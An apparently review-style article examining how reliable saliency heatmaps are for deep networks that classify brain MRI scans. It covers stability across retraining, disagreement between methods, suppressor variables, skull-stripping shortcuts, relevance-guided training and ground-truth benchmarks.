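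*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) found that maps from two independently trained copies of a 2D network differed considerably. Across two different architectures, SmoothGrad gave the least similar maps and Grad-CAM the most similar. SmoothGrad thus ranks first in one comparison and last in another, so it would be unwise to choose a method for brain scans based on its repeatability elsewhere.

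### Separating the network from the method

To find out whether the network or the method is unstable, researchers can check that the method gives consistent results on a fixed network before they retrain it. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues did this in their 2019 study of learned masks, which add grey matter to patients' scans in the smallest area that makes the network classify the scans as healthy.

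The masks were compared in two ways. The first, regional similarity, adds up how strongly each mask altered each of 120 atlas regions and takes the cosine similarity between the two lists of totals, which is 0 if the masks altered no region in common. The second swaps the masks, applying each one where the other belonged, and records the probability of Alzheimer's disease that remains. A low probability means the masks are interchangeable.

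| Difference between the two masks | Regional similarity | Remaining probability after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted to American or Australian patients, same network | 0.89 to 0.99 | Below 0.001 |
| Two scans of one patient, same network | 0.94 | 0.11 |
| Two patients, same network | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Two training runs on the same data | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Two training runs on different folds of the data | 0.65 | 0.78 |

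The first two rows show that the method is fairly stable when the network stays the same. Retraining changed the masks more than switching to another patient did. Retraining on the same scans changed them about as much as retraining on a different fold, so most of the change came from the starting weights and the training process. These differences were not reflected in accuracy, as the networks from the five folds all had balanced accuracies between 0.86 and 0.90 on the test set.

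Testing one network's mask on a retrained network is particularly informative because it measures the retrained network's output directly. With a mask that made the first network classify patients as healthy, the retrained network still gave them an average 0.82 probability of Alzheimer's disease, so it must have responded to something the mask did not repair.

However, the two networks may still have used the same parts of the brain. An optimised mask can depend on quirks of the network it was fitted to, so it might fail on another network that also relies on the hippocampus. The atlas also lists left and right structures separately. If one network used only the left hippocampus and the other only the right, their regional similarity would be 0, even though both focused on the hippocampus. The comparison with different patients is also imperfect, because the penalties for single-scan masks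 were 100 times as strong as those for group masks.

At a coarser level, the results were much more consistent. The mask's five strongest regions included at least one hippocampus and one parahippocampal gyrus in all five folds, a fusiform gyrus in four, and an amygdala in three. Retraining would have changed a detailed map but not a broad statement about the medial temporal lobe. Similarly, *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) notes that heatmaps can vary with the random seed, but finds that most of the correlations it computes from regional scores stay highly stable.

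### How equally accurate networks come to differ

A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Let *h* be the amount of atrophy in the hippocampus and *v* the enlargement of the ventricles, and let the score be

*S* = *a* · *h* + *b* · *v*

If *h* and *v* are equal in every training scan, all weights *a* and *b* that add up to 1 give the same scores. One run might end with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.1, and the next with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.8. The two networks are equally accurate on similar scans. A faithful heatmap highlights the hippocampus in the first network and the ventricles in the second, and the average of the two heatmaps shows a nearly even split that neither network has.

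More data helps if it includes people in whom *h* and *v* differ. If some healthy people have large ventricles but an intact hippocampus, the second network will give them scores that are too high, and training will correct this by shifting weight to the hippocampus. Small samples contain few such people, so chance largely determines which of the two solutions a network learns. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues likewise suggest that their networks had too few samples to learn stable features. They propose larger datasets or better starting weights, for example from a network first trained to reconstruct scans.

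### Twenty runs with 10,000 scans

A much larger study found more consistent results. Abrol, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning encodes robust discriminative neuroimaging representations to outperform standard machine learning*, used grey matter maps from 12,314 people in the UK Biobank, a British health research database. Their 3D network sorted people into ten classes, five age groups for each sex. It classified 58% of people correctly, compared with 10% expected from guessing. They repeated the training 20 times, each with a new random selection of 10,000 people.

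Abrol and colleagues then measured the relevance of each atlas region, both from gradients and by blanking one region at a time. For most regions, relevance varied little over the 20 runs, apart from a few outliers. The two methods agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.92 between their average regional scores. The researchers conclude that the estimates are robust.

Sample size is an obvious explanation for the contrast with the Alzheimer's studies. Eitel and Ritter had about 250 people left for training, and Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues had about 370 per fold. But the studies differ in other ways:

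- Age and sex affect the whole brain, so networks may have less opportunity to settle on one small region and ignore the others.
- Abrol and colleagues blurred the grey matter maps before training, which removes fine detail that could differ from run to run.
- They compared regional averages over many people. The other two studies also found more agreement at this level than in the maps themselves.
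- Region size may have contributed to the correlation of 0.92, if the regional scores were totals.

Abrol and colleagues trained the same network on samples of between 100 and 10,000 people. This could have isolated the effect of sample size on the consistency of the heatmaps, but they analysed consistency only for the largest sample.

The training sets also overlapped heavily. Two random selections of 10,000 from 12,314 people share about 81% of their members, so the results don't show whether a network trained on 10,000 other people would rely on the same regions. Abrol and colleagues recommend repeating the test on separate groups or a second dataset. The overlap does not explain why their results were more consistent than Eitel and Ritter's, because Eitel and Ritter's ten runs all used the same training scans.

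### Opposite answers from one brain-age network

Even when a result is stable across training runs, it can depend on the heatmap method. Siegel and colleagues trained a 3D ResNet-50 to predict age from FLAIR scans, a type of MRI on which white-matter lesions appear bright. The scans came from about 26,700 UK Biobank participants without neurological or psychiatric diagnoses. Such networks tend to overestimate the age of people with brain diseases, and researchers use heatmaps to identify the changes that make a patient's brain look older.

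Siegel and colleagues matched 142 people with multiple sclerosis, which often enlarges the ventricles, to healthy controls on age, sex, education, income and other characteristics. They made heatmaps with each method, blurred them, scaled each one to its 99th percentile and tested every voxel for differences between the groups.

| Method | Relevance around the ventricles in patients, compared with controls |
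|---|---|
| LRP, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation | Higher |
| SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT, Input × Gradient | Lower |

The first set of maps suggests that the network wrongly treats enlarged ventricles as a sign of ageing. The second suggests that it has learned to discount them in these patients. Siegel and colleagues argue that both cannot be true. They found the same conflict after training a second network from different starting weights, so chance in training does not explain it. Each method's maps were consistent across the two networks, but at least some of them are misleading.

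Part of the conflict might arise because the methods measure different things. If the network is saturated in patients with very large ventricles, the ventricles' contribution would be high but the gradient low, so LRP and SmoothGrad could both be right. But this would not easily explain the result for DeepLIFT, which compares each scan with an average brain and is meant to handle saturation.

The scaling could also contribute to the difference. Suppose the ventricles score 10 in both a patient and a control, but the 99th percentile is 20 in the control and 40 in the patient, whose lesions also score highly. After scaling, the ventricles are 0.5 in the control and 0.25 in the patient. "Lower" may therefore mean only lower relative to the brightest parts of the map.

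Counting the methods on each side does not settle the disagreement, because the majority could depend on how many versions of LRP a researcher includes. The table shows three methods on each side, and a seventh, Excitation Backprop, agreed with LRP. But Excitation Backprop is LRP with the z-plus rule in every layer, and Input × Gradient, on the other side, is LRP with the LRP-0 rule.

### When agreement between methods counts as evidence

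Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, propose treating heatmap methods as reviewers and networks as sources of evidence. Their framework distinguishes four outcomes:

| | Different networks give similar maps | Different networks give different maps |
|---|---|---|
| **Methods agree** | Stronger support for the highlighted regions | The networks probably learned different features |
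| **Methods disagree** | The methods explain different things | Methods and networks interact, so interpretation needs particular care |

The multiple sclerosis comparison falls in the lower left cell, since the methods disagreed in the same way for both networks.

Martin and colleagues applied eleven heatmap methods to 2D networks that distinguish Alzheimer's patients from healthy people, each using a single slice from the middle of the brain. They also trained a 3D network, which reached a balanced accuracy of 83.4%, compared with 78.7% for the best single-slice network, but they did not make heatmaps for it. The results may therefore not carry over to whole volumes.

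One study compared a ResNet with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how to combine them, in each of three viewing directions. It averaged each network's heatmaps over everyone the network had classified as a patient, kept the brightest 10% of pixels and measured the overlap between the two architectures with the Dice score. On coronal slices, which divide the front of the head from the back, the highest scores were 0.67 for LIME and 0.64 for plain backpropagation. LIME hides random combinations of image segments and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs. On sagittal slices, which divide left from right, the overlap was close to zero for all methods.

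Two random selections of 10% of the pixels would have an expected Dice score of 0.10, or 0.25 if both stayed within a brain that filled 40% of the image. The best coronal overlaps are well above 0.25. The hippocampi are prominent in the coronal slice, so both networks may have focused on them. A slice through the midline misses the hippocampi, and the two networks may have relied on different signs of the disease there.

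Gradient-based methods such as guided backpropagation, Input × Gradient and integrated gradients gave similar patterns. Martin and colleagues think this agreement supports the validity of the highlighted regions, though they also note that the methods work in similar ways. That similarity makes the agreement weaker evidence, because the methods may share errors. If each of three methods wrongly highlighted the hippocampus in 30% of networks and their errors were independent, all three would be wrong together in only 2.7% of networks. But if their errors had the same cause, such as sensitivity to the sharp border between tissue and fluid, all three could be wrong together in 30%.

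Agreement is more convincing between methods that work differently, such as a gradient map and occlusion with real tissue. The focus on the hippocampus in coronal slices has some support of this kind, since both LIME and backpropagation gave similar maps for the two architectures. But agreement would not reveal a bias in the data. The patients in the training set were on average five years older than the healthy participants, and ventricles grow with age. Both networks could have learned to use age, and a faithful method would then highlight the ventricles in both.

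## When a faithful heatmap points away from the disease

A faithful heatmap can still mislead a doctor, because the parts of a scan that help a network predict a diagnosis may not be signs of the disease. A network may use one region only to correct for noise in another, or it may rely on a shortcut.

### Subtracting the noise

A suppressor variable is a feature that carries no information about the label alone but improves prediction by cancelling noise in another feature. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, explain the problem with an example from a 2014 paper by Haufe and colleagues on linear models in brain imaging. In its simplest form, a signal *s* determines the label, and *n* is noise unrelated to it:

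*x*₁ = *s* + *n*
*x*₂ = *n*

Feature 1 predicts the label imperfectly because of the noise, and feature 2 alone does no better than guessing. But *x*₁ − *x*₂ = *s*, so a model that subtracts feature 2 from feature 1 makes no errors. Its weights are 1 and −1, which are equally large although only feature 1 is related to the label. If feature 2 contained the noise at half strength, its weight would have to be −2, twice the size of feature 1's.

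Take a case with *s* = 1 and *n* = 3. The features are 4 and 3, and the score is 1.

| Method | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | 1 | 1 |
| Input × Gradient and LRP-0 | 4 | −3 |
| Occlusion (fall in the score when the feature is 0) | 4 | −3 |
| Covariance with the score, if *s* has variance 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first three rows describe the model correctly, since it does use feature 2. A deletion test would confirm them, because removing feature 2 changes the score. Covariance instead measures how each feature varies with the score over many cases. Feature 2 gets zero because the noise has cancelled out of the score.

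### Hippocampal volume and head size

Head size can act as feature 2 in a brain scan, since people with larger heads tend to have larger hippocampi. Suppose that a healthy person's two hippocampi always make up 0.5% of the volume inside the skull, and that the disease removes 2 ml.

| Person | Volume inside the skull | Both hippocampi | 0.5% of skull volume minus hippocampi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, small head | 1,200 ml | 6 ml | 0 ml |
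| Healthy, large head | 1,600 ml | 8 ml | 0 ml |
| Patient, small head | 1,200 ml | 4 ml | 2 ml |
| Patient, large head | 1,600 ml | 6 ml | 2 ml |

A hippocampal volume of 6 ml could belong to a healthy person or a patient. Head size alone can't distinguish them, because it is the same in both groups. The last column, which combines the two measures, separates the groups perfectly. A network that learned this calculation would need the outline of the head or brain, and a faithful heatmap would highlight it. A radiologist might then wrongly conclude that the disease attacks the brain's surface or that the network relies on an artefact.

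Whether head size can act as a suppressor depends on how researchers align the scans. Rigid alignment only shifts and turns the head, so it preserves differences in head size, while affine alignment with scaling removes most of them before the network receives the scan.

Matching patients to controls by age can also create suppressors. In an unmatched dataset, age may predict the diagnosis. Matching removes that association, but hippocampi shrink with age, so age still explains some of the variation in hippocampal volume. A network could therefore improve its predictions by using signs of normal ageing elsewhere in the brain. Wilming and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a disease marker has different normal levels in men and women. A model needs the patient's sex to interpret the marker, even if the disease is equally common in both sexes.

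Head size is an input to some simple Alzheimer's classifiers. In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022) fitted a logistic regression to ADNI data using only age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. On average it outperformed a 3D convolutional network trained on the whole scans. Head size is probably not a pure suppressor in their data, though. Men made up 54% of the patients but 44% of the healthy controls, and men have larger heads on average, so head size alone would slightly predict the diagnosis.

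### How the methods handled a known suppressor

Wilming and colleagues tested heatmap methods on suppressors by generating images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that determined the label appeared in the upper left and lower left corners. A noise pattern appeared in the upper left and upper right, so the upper right pixels were suppressors. Weaker random noise covered the whole image. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images each and trained linear classifiers, which were almost perfectly accurate when the signal was strongest.

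They then measured how well each method ranked the pixels related to the label above the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. LIME and methods that shuffle one feature at a time levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP and LRP did moderately well. They tested LRP with LRP-0 and with α = 2, β = 1, and it gave the suppressor corner more importance than the lower left corner, which contained the signal without the noise pattern. Gradients also highlighted the suppressors but ranked third when the researchers scored individual images. Guided backpropagation gives the same map as the gradient in a linear model, which has no ReLUs, so this test can't be used to assess its usual faults.

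The best methods came close to a perfect score, and most of them use the covariance between features and output. One of them, PatternNet, applies this idea to each unit of a neural network. But its maps for single images closely matched its average map and barely resembled the images. Wilming and colleagues suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps. If so, the maps would do little to explain why a network diagnosed a particular patient.

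*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives similar results mathematically for a problem with two features. Several methods cannot give the suppressor zero importance when the features are correlated. The covariance method gives it zero, and so does a version of the Shapley value based on how much variance each feature explains.

Both papers use linear problems, and Wilming and colleagues do not claim that their figures apply everywhere. It is hard to estimate how often suppressors affect heatmaps of real brain scans.

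### Is highlighting a suppressor a mistake?

Wilming and colleagues argue that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical relationship with the label, because people who see a highlighted brain region will take it for a correlate or cause of the disease. A doctor who knows that the region is unrelated may instead reject a sound model.

They also object to changing one feature at a time, as gradients, occlusion and deletion tests do. In the example, both features contain the same noise, so in real data feature 2 never changes without the noise in feature 1 changing too. A deletion test therefore measures the model's response to cases that do not occur. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* also treats the example as evidence against substituting faithfulness for correctness.

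The argument for highlighting suppressors is that the model's output depends on them. Suppose a new scanner adds 2 to feature 2 and leaves feature 1 unchanged. Every score falls by 2, and patients start to look healthy. A sensitivity map would have shown the hospital that the model relies on feature 2, whereas the covariance map gives that feature zero. Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing what influences a model can help with debugging.

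Their criterion also has limits, which they acknowledge. A model may ignore many features that are related to the label. And if the information lies only in combinations of features, there may be no single feature that qualifies as important.

A heatmap that highlights a suppressor is faithful in the sense used here, but it is a mistake to interpret the suppressor as a sign of disease. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only highlighted features that are also statistically associated with the label. In Alzheimer's disease this filter might remove little, because atrophy is so widespread that most of the cortex differs between patients and controls in a large enough sample. Reporting the rejected voxels separately would be better than discarding them, since the network may be most vulnerable to a change of scanner at those voxels.

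### A cue at the edge of the stripped brain

Unlike a suppressor, a shortcut predicts the label, at least in the dataset at hand. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, by Christian Tinauer's group at the Medical University of Graz, tests whether removing the skull from scans, a routine preparation step, creates a shortcut. The group selected 990 ADNI scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 healthy controls, matched for age and sex. They aligned the scans non-linearly and trained a small 3D network on eight versions of them, some with the skull and some without.

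Two of the versions were ordinary greyscale scans. For the other six, the researchers turned every voxel brighter than a threshold white and the rest black. They used three thresholds, each a percentage of the typical brightness of white matter. At the lowest, a skull-stripped brain is little more than a white silhouette. The middle threshold also shows the ventricles, and the highest shows features of the hippocampus.

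The researchers trained each version up to 30 times, using ten splits of the data and three sets of starting weights. They kept each person's scans together in every split. They also tested the networks on 759 scans from two Austrian studies, one of patients and one of healthy volunteers. The table gives the average accuracies, including the Austrian results from the supplement to *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*.

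| Version of the scan | ADNI, with skull | ADNI, stripped | Austria, with skull | Austria, stripped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| Black and white, 13.75% threshold | 62.5% | 78.1% | 52.5% | 58.5% |
| Black and white, 27.5% threshold | 72.7% | 79.6% | 51.9% | 52.2% |
| Black and white, 41.25% threshold | 78.0% | 81.6% | 69.5% | about 68% |

On ADNI scans, removing the skull raised accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Removing all the shades of grey from the stripped scans then lowered it by at most 3.5 points. Classification therefore required very little of the contrast between grey and white matter. In heatmaps of the stripped scans, most of the relevance was at the tissue boundary.

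The researchers conclude that skull stripping creates an artificial contour, which the network learns to use as a shortcut. At the lowest threshold, stripping raised accuracy from 62.5% to 78.1%, although the stripped images contained almost nothing except the brain's outline. The outline must therefore have contained information about the diagnosis, which supports part of the researchers' conclusion.

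The heatmaps are weaker evidence than they seem. Heatmaps from the silhouettes correlated at 0.58 with those from stripped greyscale scans, compared with 0.13 for unstripped greyscale scans, but the shared outline may explain part of that similarity. The edge of a stripped brain is the sharpest border in the image, so it might be bright even in the heatmap of a network that had learned something else. The researchers also used LRP with the z-plus rule, whose maps depend very little on a network's later layers.

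### Artefact or atrophy?

The outline can predict the diagnosis without being an artefact. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain and widens the grooves in its surface, so a patient's brain mask should differ from a healthy person's. The researchers point out that non-linear alignment removes only some of this difference. They describe the features that skull stripping introduces as artificial but "well-established", because doctors already use brain volume to assess the disease. On this reading, skull stripping makes a true sign of disease easier for the network to find.

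Higher accuracy is consistent with both interpretations. *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer's disease detection* reports a similar gain, with skull stripping raising accuracy on MRI from 78.2% to 82.0%, and attributes it to the removal of noise and irrelevant features.

The Austrian scans are a better test, because an artefact of ADNI should not help elsewhere. There, the advantage of stripping greyscale scans shrank from 10.5 points to 0.6. The researchers also found that the volumes of the stripped brains differed systematically between ADNI and the Austrian studies, whereas the unstripped scans had similar distributions. They suggest that this difference caused much of the fall in accuracy.

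But an offset can also make a measure of real atrophy less accurate. Suppose a network classifies anyone with a brain mask below 1,400 ml as a patient, and masks average 1,350 ml in patients and 1,450 ml in controls. If the stripping software makes every mask 100 ml larger in a new hospital, the patients' average rises to 1,450 ml and the network classifies most of them as healthy. The patients' brains are still smaller than the controls', and moving the threshold to 1,500 ml would restore the accuracy.

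A measure that does not depend on the threshold, such as the area under the ROC curve, could show whether this happened. The researchers report such areas, but in every row they equal the average of sensitivity and specificity, apart from rounding. This is the result when the area is calculated from only the network's final yes-or-no answers, so the reported areas cannot be used to tell whether the network still ranked patients above controls.

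Two other results weaken the case that skull stripping is to blame. With the skull left in, accuracy at the middle threshold also fell on the Austrian scans, from 72.7% to 51.9%, so something other than stripping must have caused that drop. On ADNI scans with the skull, the black-and-white version at the highest threshold was more accurate than greyscale (78.0% against 71.1%), although it contains less information. The network evidently did not use all the useful information in the unstripped greyscale scans. Stripping may therefore have helped partly by making training easier.

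There is fairly strong evidence that the network used the brain's outline, but it is unclear how much of the outline's predictive value came from atrophy and how much from errors in the skull-stripping software. Researchers could skull-strip the test scans with a second program that makes different errors. If the network stayed accurate after recalibration, atrophy would be the better explanation.

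Even a faithful heatmap cannot show whether the network relied on thinner cortex or a badly placed mask, because both change the same voxels at the edge of the brain. Both produce a bright rim in the heatmap, which a radiologist could reasonably take for cortical atrophy.

A network trained on scans with the skull left in may still use shortcuts. For the version with the skull and the highest threshold, one cluster of heatmaps highlighted parts of the skull. The scanning site is another possible cue. In the pool of 3,269 scans from which the researchers chose, one site had contributed 40 scans of patients and none of controls, and another 80 scans of controls and none of patients. *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis* (Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) deals with site, sex and race as possible shortcuts. A counterfactual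 test estimates how the output would change if the same brain had been scanned at another site, which is a more direct test of the site's influence than a heatmap can provide.

### Training a network to keep its relevance inside the brain

The Graz group had earlier tried to prevent such shortcuts during training. Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, computed a heatmap for each scan while the network was learning and added its relevance to the quantity that training minimises:

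loss = classification error − total relevance inside the brain mask

The training method assumes that a scan's total relevance is fixed, so rewarding relevance inside the brain amounts to penalising it outside. The network receives the whole scan, including the skull, so the input has no mask edge for it to exploit. The mask used to reward relevance covers the entire brain, so training does not favour the hippocampus or any other region.

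They tested the method on 264 scans of 128 patients and 378 scans of 290 healthy people from Graz, all made with the same scanning protocol. The table gives balanced accuracies.

| Alignment | Skull left in | Skull stripped | Skull left in, relevance-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Non-linear | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

Relevance-guided training gave the best result with every kind of alignment. The differences are uncertain, because accuracy varied by about 3 to 6 points between the five folds of the data. The study also had no separate test set, and the researchers chose the unguided networks by their accuracy on the same folds they report. A logistic regression using only the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles reached 82.0% accuracy, about the same as the best unguided network.

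Guidance changed the heatmaps more than the accuracy. Without it, relevance lay mostly where it would reflect overall brain volume, but guidance moved it to the deep grey and white matter beside the ventricles. This location is plausible, although the disease does not begin there.

Linear alignment, which gave the highest accuracy, used only shifts and rotations here, so differences in head size remained. To correct for them, a network would need information from the outline of the brain or skull. If the guided network relied only on tissue around the ventricles, it must have worked without that correction or made it another way.

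Tinauer and colleagues computed relevance with the z-plus rule, which ignores negative contributions, so a guided network could use the skull as evidence against the disease without being penalized. To test for this, researchers could swap the skulls between patients' and controls' scans and leave the brains in place. If a network ignores the skull, its output should hardly change.

*Disease‐driven domain generalization for neuroimaging‐based assessment of Alzheimer's disease* describes a stronger form of guidance, which directs a network towards regions that earlier saliency maps had linked to each diagnosis. If those maps reflected a shortcut, this training could reinforce it. As independent checks, the study tested the network on several cohorts and found that the regions it highlighted correlated strongly with post-mortem signs of the disease. That correlation makes the highlighted regions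 more plausible, but it does not show what the network used.

### More faithful, or only better placed?

*Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training that improves the location of heatmaps also makes them more faithful. It used 3,064 two-dimensional MRI slices from 233 people with one of three types of brain tumour. Radiologists had outlined each tumour, which gave a reference for location that Alzheimer's scans lack.

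Their training method rewards a network when its Grad-CAM map flips or crops in the same way as the image. It never uses the tumour outlines. They compared a ResNet-50 trained this way with one trained normally, using five-fold cross-validation with each patient's slices kept in the same fold.

| Measure | Normal training | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|
| Classification accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
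| Brightest pixel lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of relevance in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Removal of whole image segments (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The heatmaps were better placed, but the three tests of faithfulness disagreed. Insertion improved and deletion became worse, though both changes were smaller than the variation between folds, and the segment-removal test showed no difference. For meningiomas, one of the tumour types, insertion became worse and deletion improved. Akter and colleagues conclude that researchers should measure location and faithfulness separately.

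Their data also show why a heatmap that highlights areas outside the tumour may be correct. Earlier work had found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from other parts of the image, partly because of how the slices were chosen. Both networks classified pituitary tumours with more than 94% accuracy, yet less than 6% of the relevance lay in those tumours. If the networks were recognising the type from the surrounding anatomy, moving the relevance into the tumour without changing the network would make the heatmap less faithful.

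The experiment is limited evidence about the Graz method because it used 2D images, one random seed and a different training objective. Deletion scores are also hard to compare between two networks, because one may be more sensitive to blanked pixels anywhere in the image. Deleting pixels in random order for each network would help separate this sensitivity from heatmap quality.

The same distinction applies to relevance-guided training. Tinauer and colleagues accepted guided networks only if at least 90% of the relevance lay inside the brain, so well-placed heatmaps were a condition of the experiment and cannot count as a finding. An unguided heatmap that highlights the skull may already be faithful. The training is meant to change the network so that a faithful heatmap falls inside the brain, and the higher accuracy suggests that the network did change. But training could also move the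 relevance into the brain while the network continues to use the skull, and the heatmap would then no longer reveal that shortcut.

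## Benchmarks in which the right region is known

Researchers can address the lack of ground truth by creating a task in which the relevant region is known. They either add a signal to the scans or construct a label that can be predicted from only one part of the brain. A heatmap that highlights other areas is then probably wrong, although those areas can be useful to the network even in these tasks.

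### Artificial lesions in brain slices

Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, trained a 2D network to tell brain slices with lesions from slices without. The slices came from a public collection of MRI scans, and the lesions were two faint discs, each 10 pixels wide. They also put the same lesions on Perlin noise, a cloudy computer-generated pattern. Average accuracy was 94% on brain slices and 98% on noise.

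They then scored heatmaps of 200 test images with lesions. Plain gradients did well on both backgrounds. LRP with its basic rule did well on brain slices but less well on noise. Guided backpropagation, deconvolution and PatternNet mostly reproduced the background. Nie and colleagues' theory predicts this for guided backpropagation.

One score, the area under the ROC curve, was misleading. It measures how often a heatmap ranks a lesion pixel above a pixel elsewhere, and almost every method did well on it. The lesions cover only about 0.6% of the image, and much of the rest is empty background, which is easy to rank below a lesion. If the brain filled half the image, a heatmap that coloured the whole brain evenly would score 0.75 without locating any lesions. Budding and colleagues put more trust in two precision measures, which depend on the share of highlighted pixels that lie in a lesion.

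In slices without lesions, the gradient and basic LRP maps sometimes showed spots that looked like lesions, which Budding and colleagues call spurious. However, a gradient can be high where the network would respond if a lesion appeared, and such a map would describe the network correctly but still mislead a radiologist.

Oliveira, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking the Influence of Pre-training on Explanation Performance in MR Image Classification*, made the task harder by putting lesions in every image. Each slice had three to five bright lesions, either all round or all irregular, and a 2D VGG-16 had to say which. They defined the two shapes by compactness:

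compactness = 4π · area / perimeter²

Round lesions had to have a compactness above 0.8 and irregular ones below 0.4. For comparison, a circle has a compactness of 1 and a square 0.79. Oliveira and colleagues scored each heatmap by taking its *n* highest-scoring pixels, where *n* is the number of lesion pixels in the image, and calculating the share that lay inside lesions. A perfect heatmap scores 1.

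Most of the networks were more than 90% accurate, but the heatmap scores for single images ranged from very good to very poor with every method, even on the 2,371 test images that all the networks classified correctly. Among equally accurate networks, those pretrained on brain slices gave better heatmaps than those pretrained on everyday photographs.

Some of the low scores may be due to the benchmark. Since all the lesions in an image are the same type, a network could classify the image from one clear lesion and ignore the rest. If an image had four lesions of equal size and the network used one, a faithful heatmap would score only about 0.25. Oliveira and colleagues report that the heatmaps usually missed some of the lesions. They also point out that the tissue around a lesion could act as a suppressor variable, because it helps the network subtract the background from the lesion. The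 dataset is now part of the benchmarking platform *EXACT* (2024), so these questions affect later comparisons too.

### Simulated ageing

Hofmann, Beyer and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Interpretability of Deep Learning Models for Human Neuroimaging*, used LRP to study 3D networks that predict a person's age from MRI. They first checked LRP in a simulation that used a 2D network and artificial rings in place of heads. As a ring "aged", it lost tissue at its inner and outer edges and gained lesions. The network predicted the rings' ages with an average error of 2.8 years. LRP highlighted the edges and the lesions, with mostly negative relevance for intact tissue and positive relevance for damage.

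The result is encouraging, but the test was easy. All the simulated atrophy was at the ring's edges, which are also the sharpest borders in the image, so an edge detector would have highlighted the same places. The simulation also didn't include any other heatmap method for comparison.

According to the survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a follow-up study on real brains found strong correlations between the LRP maps and known markers of ageing, such as ventricular volume. Other known markers, such as the fluid-filled spaces around blood vessels, were missing or wrongly attributed. Without ground truth, it is hard to tell whether the network ignored these markers or LRP failed to show them.

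Guo, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024), in *Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning*, trained two 3D networks of identical design to predict age from real T1-weighted scans of the same 3,027 people. For one network, they altered the scans to enlarge the lateral ventricles in proportion to age, by giving white matter voxels at the border the brightness of fluid. They changed no voxels in the youngest 5% of people and all the white matter voxels directly next to the ventricles in the oldest 5%. On 370 ADNI participants, the average error was 4.33 years for the network trained on the altered scans and 4.87 years for the other.

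The reference map was the average difference between the altered and original scans, a thin shell around the ventricles. Guo and colleagues compared heatmaps from seven methods with this map. They reported each result relative to the masked gradient, a plain gradient map with everything outside the brain set to zero.

| Method | Correlation with the reference, relative to the masked gradient |
|---|---|
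| Integrated gradients | 87% higher |
| Input × Gradient | 56% higher |
| Gradient SHAP (averages gradients between the scan and randomly chosen baseline scans) | 10% lower |
| Plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Guided Grad-CAM | Typically more than 75% lower |

The methods in the last row did badly because most of their relevance lay outside the brain. Inside the brain, the plain and masked gradients have identical values, so masking alone explains the difference in their results. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a mask might also improve the two guided methods. The ranking therefore partly reflects which maps were masked.

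The top two methods may also have had an unfair advantage. Both used zero as the baseline, which favours bright tissue such as white matter, and most of the shell was still white matter in people whose ventricles grew only a little. The reference is also incomplete. Enlarging the ventricles improved the predictions by only about half a year, so the network was probably still using real signs of age elsewhere, which a faithful heatmap should show.

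Researchers can also alter scans after training, for example by simulating atrophy in one region and checking that the heatmap stays stable. Stability is a doubtful goal, though, because a faithful heatmap should change if the simulated atrophy changes what the network responds to.

### Changing the label instead of the scan

Siegel and colleagues object that adding lesions turns the task into detecting artificial patterns. They left the scans of about 45,000 UK Biobank participants unaltered and constructed the labels instead. The Biobank supplies measurements of each brain region made by software, such as the volume of the left hippocampus, and a network can learn to predict them from the scan.

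A raw measurement does not work as a test, because it varies with head size and age, which affect the whole brain. A network could therefore estimate hippocampal volume from the ventricles, and a heatmap that highlighted the ventricles might be right. Siegel and colleagues remove these shared influences in four steps:

1. Collect the measurements of other regions, 99 for targets deep in the brain and 444 for targets in the cortex. Leave out every measurement of the target structure, on both sides of the brain.
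2. Apply principal component analysis (PCA), which combines correlated measurements into a few components, ordered by how much of the variation between people each one captures. Overall brain size might dominate the first component.
3. Use linear regression to predict the target measurement *y* from the first *K* components.
4. Subtract the prediction and keep the remainder as the new target.

*y*(corrected) = *y* − (*b*₀ + *b*₁ · PC₁ + … + *b*ₖ · PCₖ), with *k* = *K*

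An invented example shows how this changes the meaning of the target.

| Person | Hippocampus | Expected from the rest of the brain | Corrected target |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 ml | 4.4 ml | −0.4 ml |
| B | 3.6 ml | 3.2 ml | +0.4 ml |

Person B has the smaller hippocampus but the higher target, because the hippocampus is large for that brain.

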